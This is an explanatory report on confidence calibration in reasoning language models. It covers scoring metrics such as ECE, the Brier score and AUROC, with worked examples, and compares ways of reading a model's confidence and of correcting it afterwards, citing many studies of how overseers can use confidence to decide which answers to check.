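# Confidence calibration in reasoning models, and whether it makes their answers better aligned and easier to oversee

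## What is calibrated confidence in a model that reasons?

Confidence calibration is how closely a language model's stated confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions, writes "90% sure" beside each answer, and gets seventy right. Seventy may be a good score if the questions were hard, but the stated confidence is twenty points too high, and a reader who relied on it would expect ten errors when there are thirty.

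Suppose checking an answer costs the user $1 and always catches an error, while acting on a wrong answer costs $5. If the answers were right 90% of the time, as stated, leaving one unchecked would lose the user 50 cents on average, so checking would not be worth the money. At 70%, the average loss is $1.50, so the user should check everything. A user who trusts the stated 90% checks nothing and loses $150 over the hundred answers, when checking them all would have cost $100. Real errors can be far more expensive and harder to spot. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the examples of leading models inventing case citations and court decisions with complete confidence, and of wrong drug dosages that a non-expert cannot easily detect.

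Weather forecasters worked on calibration long before computer scientists did. Articles on attaching weights or percentages to forecasts go back to 1906 and 1920, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to score them. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters would misstate their expectations to get a better score. His score removes that incentive by penalising the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. He also checked 85 rain forecasts against the weather and found that when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained half the time. Early studies of calibration in modern language models, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense date to 2020 and 2021, used the probabilities that a model assigns to the words it writes. Two papers in 2022 had models assess their own answers. Lin,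 Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence after each of its answers to arithmetic problems, to their knowledge the first demonstration of its kind. Two months later Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models at the AI company Anthropic propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Larger models did better at both tasks. Measuring calibration has since spread less than one might expect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them, though they offer the review as an illustration, not a complete survey.

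### How a reasoning model learns to reason

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought, called its reasoning trace, before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how one such model was trained. The model is instructed to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It writes sixteen attempts at each question, and a program checks the final answers by comparing mathematics results with the known solution and running code against a set of test cases. Training makes the attempts that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely. Apart from a reward for using the tags properly, the reward in this first recipe depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning. Even so, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%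 during training, and the traces grew steadily longer, with more checking and more second attempts.

*Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a second model to predict which responses people will prefer. RLVR replaces that model with a program that checks answers, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a sound derivation. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) regard this as an incentive to guess with confidence.

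### Confidence in words and confidence in tokens

There are two ways to measure a model's confidence. Verbalized confidence is a probability or level of certainty that the model states in its output, such as "61%" or "medium confidence". Token-level confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or fragments of words) it writes. Anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate it without asking the model how confident it is.

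Token probabilities and verbalized confidence can disagree because the first applies to a particular string of words and the second to a claim. As Lin and colleagues observe, when a claim can be paraphrased in many ways, each paraphrase may have a low probability. For example, when a model is asked who the first president of the United States was, the probability is split among "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", even if the model gives almost no probability to anyone else. A verbalized confidence of 95% is meant to apply to the claim however the model words it, but that number depends on how the request for it is worded.

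Reasoning complicates both token probabilities and verbalized confidence. A reasoning model has usually settled on its answer in the trace before it writes the final answer, so the answer's tokens have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. Damani and colleagues use this to explain why token probabilities were badly overconfident in their tests. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence that the model states before reasoning from confidence that it states afterwards, since only the later statement can draw on the trace. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and most users see only the stated confidence.

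### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p* it uses, a fraction *p* of the answers given that confidence are right. In symbols, Pr(right | confidence = *p*) = *p*. A model is overconfident if its stated confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are right, as when it states 90% confidence in a set of answers and 70% of them are right. It is underconfident if its stated confidence is below that share.

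Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps anyone find its errors. That depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that states 0.6 confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The three hypothetical models below each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly.

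| Model | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Separates right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 answers | Yes | Not at all |
| B | 99% on the 70 right answers, 90% on the 30 wrong ones | No, badly overconfident | Perfectly |
| C | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | Yes | Partly |

Model A's user knows how many errors to expect but can't tell which answers are wrong. Model B's confidence figures would mislead anyone who took them at face value, but a user who noticed that the wrong answers all have 90% confidence could find every one of them. With Model C, which is the best one can reasonably hope for, a user who checks the forty doubtful answers catches 24 of the 30 errors.

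A simulation by Yona and colleagues shows how many right answers are lost when a model's confidence only weakly separates them from wrong ones. The simulated model is well calibrated, errs on 25% of questions, and separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods usually do. Withholding its less confident answers to bring the error rate down to 5% would discard 52% of the right ones. Brier had already made a similar point about rain forecasts. He wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because the most useful ones are generally near 0% or 100%.

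### Why calibration belongs to a set of answers

A single wrong answer given with 90% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since one in ten answers at that confidence should be wrong. Each question typically has only one observed outcome, so, as *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) explains, researchers group answers of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. The paper also shows that if many people have answered a single question, researchers can compare the model's probabilities for that question with the spread of people's answers.

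Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that once a model has written its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which. A confidence of 90% describes that uncertainty. An overseer, a person who must decide whether to accept, check or reject a model's answer, can use calibrated confidence to estimate how often answers will be correct over many such decisions, but it does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

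Calibration also depends on which answers go into the set. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) defines it over a joint distribution of predictions and correct labels, so changing the questions can change a model's calibration even if the model stays the same. For example, a model might state 80% confidence in every answer on a test that is half history and half medicine. If it gets 95% of the history questions and 65% of the medicine questions right, it is calibrated on the test as a whole but overconfident for a doctor who asks it only about medicine.

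A claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete without specifying the questions, because calibration on one set may not carry over to another, as experiments from 2022 showed. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, where its median accuracy across problem types was 21%. They then tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, where its median accuracy was 65%. Their baseline was a single fixed confidence, chosen because it scored best on the training problems. On the questions with several answers, the trained model's confidence was off by about 16 points and still too low, while the baseline was off by 31. On multiplication and division, where accuracy had changed less, the trained model was off by 19 points and the baseline by under 9. Kadavath and colleagues trained models on trivia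 to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and a word-prediction test, mostly because they were too low. Including those other tasks in the training helped a great deal.

### What "better aligned answers" can mean

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives an influential definition of an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. It includes calibration under honesty, so the assistant should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. But people who say that calibration makes answers better aligned may mean that the answers are right more often, that they fit what people want and what is safe, or that they are honest about their uncertainty.

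Calibration does not by itself make a model right more often. A model that gets one question in ten right and says "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Lin and colleagues held GPT-3's answers fixed and trained only its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained answers and confidence together, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared two versions of the same small model. One was rewarded only for correct answers, and the other was also penalized for misstated confidence. With the penalty, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 rather than 0.37, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% versus 63.0%). Calibration could still produce more right answers indirectly, for instance in a system that samples several answers and gives more weight to the confident ones.

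Calibration is even less useful for judging whether an answer is safe or what people want. DeepSeek trained for these qualities separately, adding one reward model built from 66,000 pairs of responses ranked by preference and another built from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A model can be well calibrated when it gives correct instructions for making a poison with 95% confidence, but it should not give them. Calibration also requires an agreed right answer to compare the confidence against, and often there is none. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* acknowledges that its criteria are all at least somewhat subjective, and it leaves those who deploy a system responsible for how they define alignment. Where calibration does help with safety, it will mostly be by warning people not to act on doubtful answers.

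Honesty about uncertainty is the sense closest to calibration, but a model can have one without the other. Lin and colleagues note that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs, which they count as a kind of dishonesty. Kadavath and colleagues treat calibration as one part of honesty, along with truthfulness, self-knowledge, explainability and not deceiving people. Yona and colleagues want each expression of doubt to match the model's internal uncertainty about that particular answer, which they call faithful uncertainty. A model that hedges every answer to the same degree can be calibrated without being faithful in this sense. A model may also be internally certain of a false answer and state that certainty faithfully, which Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake. If it makes many such mistakes, it is both honest and overconfident.

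## How is confidence read from a reasoning model and scored?

To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence value for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer is right. There are at least five ways to get the confidence value. The model can state a number. Researchers can compute one from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or they can ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability it gives to the word "yes". They can also count how often repeated attempts agree, or train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activity. These methods differ in how much computation and how much access to the model they require.

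| Method | What the user needs | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | The model's text | Almost none |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | None |
| Probability of "yes" | Token probabilities | One short extra query |
| Agreement among sampled answers | The model's text | Often 10 or 20 full attempts |
| Probe | Internal activity, plus marked answers for training | Almost none after training |

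### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to instruct the model to finish with a confidence from 0 to 100. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) points out that users of many widely deployed models cannot see the token probabilities. A stated number is therefore often the only measure of confidence they can get from a single answer.

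Models use very little of the confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence on questions about academic subjects, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, and it was right 85% of the time when it gave that number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small reasoning models also gave mostly high values. Fewer than 5% of their responses carried a confidence below 0.5, and both wrong and right answers clustered at the top of the scale.

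Changing the scale helps a little. When Dai and Wang asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20, every model's ratings captured more of the available information about whether its answers were right. On a measure where 1 means the ratings capture all of that information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. But when the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' ratings stayed near the top.

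The wording of the request can matter far more. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a label on a five-step scale from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. If all three formats measured the same confidence, they would rank the answers in much the same order, but the rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 means an identical order. None of the five was a reasoning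 model and the largest had 7 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. Still, a calibration result for stated confidence applies only to the prompt used until someone has tried others.

Reasoning models sometimes fail to give a usable confidence number when asked for one. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked the reasoning model Qwen3-14B for its confidence on four sets of factual questions. On one set, 28% of its attempts contained no usable number, so any calibration score for that set describes only the other 72% of attempts.

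In a variant tested by Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, models spread their probability over all the possible answers, which makes them consider alternatives to their first guess. On a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, this method matched the best result of the strongest competing method with about a sixth of the computation. It suits multiple-choice questions best, because an open question may have too many possible answers to list.

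### Why the answer's own probability misleads after reasoning

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The product shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of five tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of only 0.59. Researchers therefore often average over the tokens instead.

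Token probabilities measure confidence fairly well in models that answer without reasoning. Kumaran tested four such models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and scored each confidence measure by AUROC, which is 0.5 when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance and 1 when it separates them perfectly. Token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated confidence between 0.51 and 0.68. Token probabilities lost this advantage in reasoning models, where stated confidence did better in four of the seven tests that had both measures.

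The likely reason is that the trace has usually settled the answer already, which is also how Damani and colleagues explained overconfident token probabilities. If a trace about a length in a picture ends with "so it must be 3 inches", the model only has to copy that into its final answer, so "3 inches" gets a probability near 1 whether or not it is right. Any doubt, such as between two ways of reading the ruler, was in the trace, and the probabilities of the final tokens no longer reflect it.

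Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They tested it on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by giving Qwen3-VL-8B the same questions with and without an instruction to reason first. They used a ratio to measure how well the answer's probability ranked right answers above wrong ones. The ratio is 1 when discarding the least confident answers first removes errors as fast as possible, and 0 when it does no better than discarding answers at random. On mathematics problems with images, reasoning raised accuracy from 64% to 70% but lowered the ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. A version of the model trained to reason got 80% right, but its ratio was 0.01, so its token probabilities were almost useless for finding its wrong answers.

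Reasoning changes many things at once, so these figures alone don't show that the trace's commitment to an answer inflates confidence. To test this, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions on which the trace mentioned the model's final answer, blanked out every mention of it, and recomputed the probability of that same answer. Accuracy stayed the same because the answers were fixed, but the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without any reasoning. Blanking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. They also found that longer traces went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the inflation.

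This is good evidence for the mechanism on general questions about images. The evidence is harder to interpret for mathematics, where blanking the answer also helped but blanking random tokens made the ranking much worse, possibly because it disrupted the working. The method also misses any trace in which the model commits to an answer without writing it out.

An inflated probability can still rank answers usefully. Damani and colleagues averaged the token probabilities of a small text-only reasoning model's answers to questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.36, about the same as for the confidence the model stated. Yet the AUROC was 0.72, the highest of all the methods they compared on those questions. On six other sets of questions, the AUROC fell to 0.60. Anyone using token probabilities from a reasoning model should therefore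 test them on the intended task and not treat them as the chance that an answer is correct.

### Asking whether the answer is correct

Instead of reading the probability of the answer, researchers can show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of "yes". Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, compute confidence as

confidence = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

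If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Yeom and colleagues call this verbalized confidence, but it is a token-level measure, since the model never outputs the 0.75. This measure also avoids the problem of paraphrases.

The model's own trace is still in its context when it judges the answer, and the results with reasoning models are mixed. Welch and colleagues found that answer-token probabilities rose across the board but the probability of "yes" did not. On mathematics problems with images, the ranking ratio for the probability of "yes" rose from 0.47 without reasoning to 0.56 with it, but was only 0.29 in the version trained to reason. On questions that need outside knowledge, the ratio fell from 0.47 to 0.44, and to 0.19 in the trained version. They recommend using the probability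 of "yes" as a fallback when sampling many answers is impractical, because it takes less computation. Very small models may be unable to judge their work at all. In Yeom and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-1B got 3.3% of competition mathematics problems right, and its confidence was too high by about 84 percentage points.

The question can also change to suit the task. For conversations in which information arrives a piece at a time, *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) proposes asking whether the information so far is enough to make the answer the only correct one. A correct guess made before there is enough information should then get a low confidence.

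### Sampling several answers

An unsure model will often give different answers to the same question. Researchers can therefore measure confidence by running the question, say, ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and taking the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven of the ten match, the confidence is 0.7. When the answers are sentences, researchers first group the ones that mean the same thing.

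Agreement between repeated attempts remains a good measure of confidence for reasoning models because each attempt reasons from the beginning. Doubt that isn't visible in a single trace can show up as different conclusions across attempts. On the mathematics problems with images, Welch and colleagues' ratio for agreement was 0.35 without reasoning, 0.68 with it and 0.77 in the model trained to reason. The exception was a test of recognising pet breeds, which needs little reasoning. The ratio on that test fell from 0.53 to 0.26 when the model reasoned first.

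The main drawback is the cost of generating ten full traces, each of which can take thousands of tokens on a hard problem. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. Ten attempts also give a coarse scale, with nothing between 0.7 and 0.8. And if the model makes the same mistake every time, its wrong answer gets a confidence of 1, which more samples won't correct.

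### Training a probe on hidden states

As a network processes each token it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. A linear probe turns that list into a probability of being right:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are weights that researchers fit to answers already marked right or wrong, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe avoids the problem with answer tokens because it is trained to predict whether the answer is right, rather than which word comes next.

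Xi and colleagues used 10,000 trivia questions to train probes on two reasoning models. The probes read the hidden state after the reasoning trace and just before the answer. On new trivia questions, the probe for Qwen3-14B had an average gap of 1.5 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 17.8 for the model's stated confidence. On SimpleQA, where the model answered under 7% of the factual questions correctly, the gap was 7.5 points for the probe and 66.1 for stated confidence. Across four sets of questions and both models, the probe's gap was 5 to 38 times smaller than the gap for stated confidence.

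A probe may not stay calibrated on other kinds of question. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe still ranked answers usefully on competition mathematics, but its probabilities were inaccurate. Damani and colleagues trained a probe whose gap was 0.10 on questions that matched its training and 0.38 on six other sets, which included mathematics and science. Their probe read the network's final layer. Xi and colleagues found that probes near the output transfer worst, so a probe on a middle layer might have done better. But the four sets on which Xi and colleagues' probe did well were all short factual questions, which makes transfer easier. Damani and colleagues also trained a second language model to predict correctness. Its gap grew from 0.07 to 0.24, and using it requires running two large models.

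A probe's score may also reflect how hard the question is more than whether the answer is right. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, the probe on Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of only 0.65, and choosing the attempt with the highest probe score did about as well as a majority vote. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answers to a question would disagree with each other. In 12 of 24 tests, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe worked. A confidence score that mostly reflects the difficulty of the question can still be well calibrated and useful, but it doesn't show that the network has evaluated the answer it is about to give.

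### Three scores for the same hundred answers

Once every answer has a confidence and a verdict, researchers usually calculate some or all of three scores. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, usually ten ranges of equal width:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) × |aⱼ − cⱼ|

N is the number of answers, nⱼ is the number in group j, aⱼ is the share of those nⱼ answers that are correct, and cⱼ is the group's average confidence. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

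The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where zᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Unlike ECE, this metric is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when each confidence equals the true probability. This is why researchers can also use it as a training reward.

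AUROC measures discrimination. It takes every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has more confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.95 and gets 45 of them right (75%). It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.60 and gets 20 right (50%). Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16

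Brier score = (45 × 0.05² + 15 × 0.95² + 20 × 0.40² + 20 × 0.60²) / 100 ≈ 0.24

The 15 wrong answers at 0.95 account for more than half of that Brier score. AUROC compares each of the 65 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones, which makes 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence score in 45 × 20 = 900 pairs, and the scores tie in 45 × 15 + 20 × 20 = 1,075. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (900 + 537.5) / 2,275 ≈ 0.63.

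The table compares these scores with what the same answers would get under two other sets of confidences.

| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 60, 0.60 on 40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 on all 100 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 on the same 60, 0.50 on the same 40 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

The model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.65 has a perfect ECE and a slightly better Brier score than the original model, but its confidences don't help an overseer choose which answers to check. An overseer with time to check 40 answers could use the original model's confidences to pick the 40 at 0.60, and would find 20 of the 35 errors. With 0.65 on every answer, the overseer would have to choose at random and would find 14 on average.

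Replacing 0.95 with 0.75 and 0.60 with 0.50 gives the best result on all three scores. The answers stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change and the overseer would check the same 40. But the overseer would now expect 15 errors among the 60 unchecked answers, which is the true number, rather than the three implied by a confidence of 0.95.

### What each score leaves out

A decomposition from weather forecasting shows why the Brier score can favour the constant model. It splits the score into three terms:

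Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error here is like ECE but with squared gaps. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when confidence separates answers into more and less accurate groups. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it doesn't depend on confidence. In the example, the original model's score is 0.028 − 0.015 + 0.2275 = 0.2405. The constant model has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.2275. This is lower, and therefore better, because the original model's calibration error is larger than its resolution.

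Ghosh and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They compared stated confidence, a probe, and agreement among ten samples on 842 questions. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly.

| Source of confidence | ECE, 15 groups | ECE, 10 groups | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
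| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, but it stayed close to the overall accuracy and rarely went above 0.5 after calibration. Agreement had about twice the ECE but also twice the resolution. It had the best Brier score of the three because, in this case, its better separation of right from wrong answers outweighed its worse calibration.

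The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between tests. In Yeom and colleagues' results, Llama-3-3B had a Brier score of 0.097 after their training and Qwen-3-8B had 0.206. Lower scores are better, but Llama's confidence was less useful than a constant. Llama got only 8.6% of the problems right, and stating 8.6% confidence every time would have scored 0.078. Qwen's confidence was more useful than a constant, since it got about half the problems right and stating 50% every time would have scored about 0.25.

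Unlike ECE, AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, not whether they match the model's accuracy. In the worked example, it would still be 0.63 if the model had stated 0.99 and 0.98. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. Right answers are easy to separate from wrong ones when a test combines very easy and very hard questions, which is why Xi and colleagues' probe scored higher across different questions than among answers to the same question.

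Researchers report several scores together because of these blind spots. In one of Wang, Luo and colleagues' experiments, training with a reward for calibration lowered a model's ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model would have seemed better judged by ECE alone, though its confidence was no more helpful for finding errors.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model with an ECE of 0 may still have large calibration errors on particular subjects. Splitting the results by topic or difficulty would reveal them.

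### How grouping and marking change the result

ECE depends on how researchers draw the groups. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.92 and gets all of them right, and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.98 and gets 45 right. With ten groups, all 100 answers fall between 0.9 and 1, where confidence and accuracy both average 0.95, so ECE is 0. With twenty groups, the two sets of answers fall into different groups, each off by 0.08, so ECE is 0.08. Since models give most of their answers one of a few high confidence values, cases like this are likely. With too many groups, some hold only a few answers, so their accuracy differs from their average confidence by chance, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above 0.

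The grouping often changes the numbers without changing the conclusion. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested two ways of correcting a model's confidence and calculated ECE under five grouping rules. The uncorrected model's ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but it and the two corrected versions always ranked in the same order. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) varied the number of groups from 5 to 25 and found every time that two models were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English. Small differences are less reliable. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, the probe's ECE is over a third higher than that of stated confidence with 15 groups, but almost the same with 10.

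Several methods avoid fixed ranges. Researchers can put an equal number of answers in each group, or choose the number of groups based on the data, as *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) does. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version of ECE that has no groups. Some papers also report a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight. In the worked example, this would be 0.167 instead of 0.16. Two papers that both report "calibration error" may therefore be using different measures.

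All of these scores also depend on marking each answer right or wrong, and marking errors look like miscalibration. If a grading program rejects correct answers because of their formatting, a calibrated model will seem overconfident. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades and found five errors, all correct mathematics answers that the program marked wrong. That is about one in ten of the grades they checked from that program, which is higher than the ECE of any method in their comparison. The grading error rate was much lower on factual questions.

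### Why a more accurate model can look better calibrated

Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95. One gets 60% right and the other 80%. They behave identically as far as confidence goes, and neither gives any sign of which answers are wrong. But the first has an ECE of 0.35 and the second 0.15, and their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.18. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the general formulas for a model with accuracy a that always states confidence q:

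ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a × (1 − 2q)

When q is above one half, higher accuracy lowers the Brier score, and it also lowers ECE as long as the model is overconfident. Most language models are in this position. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE, so the further one model was ahead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's.

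They propose several ways to remove this effect. One is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which typically kept 78% of the questions in their tests. Another keeps all the questions but gives the stronger model's errors more weight, until its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's. They applied such controls to comparisons of small models with large ones, and of models with and without reasoning. In 265 cases, the model that had looked better calibrated was worse calibrated under the controls.

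The controlled scores help researchers judge whether a method such as reasoning has improved a model's confidence or only its accuracy. Someone deciding how far to trust one model's stated confidence needs the ordinary ECE instead, measured on their own kind of question. For example, a model that always states 0.80 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it appears overconfident by 20 points if researchers reweight its answers to an accuracy of 60%.

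The scores can become meaningless when accuracy is very low. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports that Llama 3 got 23% of four-option questions right in Chinese, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. It still got a good Brier score because its confidence was also about 23%.

### Correcting confidence after training

Mapping 0.95 to 0.75 and 0.60 to 0.50 in the worked example is a correction that someone could apply without retraining the model. The usual method is temperature scaling. It divides the log-odds of each confidence by a number T:

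ln(c′ / (1 − c′)) = ln(c / (1 − c)) / T

Here c is the old confidence and c′ is the new one. Researchers choose T to fit a set of answers they have already marked. If T is above 1, every confidence moves towards one half. With T = 2.68, the example's 0.95 becomes 0.75 and its 0.60 becomes 0.54, and ECE falls from 0.16 to about 0.015.

Temperature scaling never moves a confidence from above one half to one half or below, which is a serious limitation for models that are usually wrong. Yeom and colleagues applied temperature scaling to Llama-3-8B, which got 13% of competition mathematics problems right, and ECE fell only from 0.496 to 0.384. If nearly all the model's confidences were above one half, no temperature could have brought ECE much below 0.37. For Qwen-3-8B, which got 46% right, ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.121.

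Platt scaling removes this limit by adding a second number that shifts all the log-odds up or down. Isotonic regression is more flexible still. It replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed near it, without reversing the order of any two. On the worked example it would give exactly 0.75 and 0.50. But a flexible method can also fit noise in a small sample. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, which had 1,065 marked items divided among several categories, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.143 to 0.073, while isotonic regression lowered it only to 0.108.

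None of these corrections makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling keeps confidences in the same order, so AUROC does not change. Isotonic regression can merge nearby values into ties, which may change AUROC slightly. If a model states 95% confidence for half of its answers, a correction moves all of them to the same new number, and the errors among them are as hard to find as before.

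The corrections also depend on marked answers that resemble the ones the model will give in use. Mapping 0.95 to 0.75 is right only while 75% of the answers given at 0.95 are correct. If the same model gets 40% of its 0.95 answers right on harder questions, the corrected confidence is 35 points too high. Xi and colleagues argue that this is why temperature scaling and isotonic regression transfer poorly between kinds of question. In their tests, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.18 on trivia and 0.66 on SimpleQA, so taking 18 points off the confidence of every answer would have left a gap of nearly 50 points on SimpleQA. To correct a model's confidence, a hospital would need experts to mark a sample of answers to its own questions, and a new sample whenever the model or the questions changed.

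## How well calibrated are reasoning models, and does longer thinking help?

Most reasoning models are overconfident, though usually less so than comparable models that don't write long reasoning traces (called ordinary models below). The improvement is clearest on mathematics, science and moderately hard trivia. On obscure facts, smaller reasoning models tend to be worse calibrated than ordinary ones. Longer thinking improves calibration mainly when it also improves accuracy. These findings are about stated confidence, not token probabilities.

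### Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to solve a problem step by step, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). The six sets of 1,000 questions covered trivia, mathematics and other academic subjects. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration score.

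In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues trace this to the multiple-choice format. The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they picked the nearest one. The list of options revealed their error, which an open question would not do.

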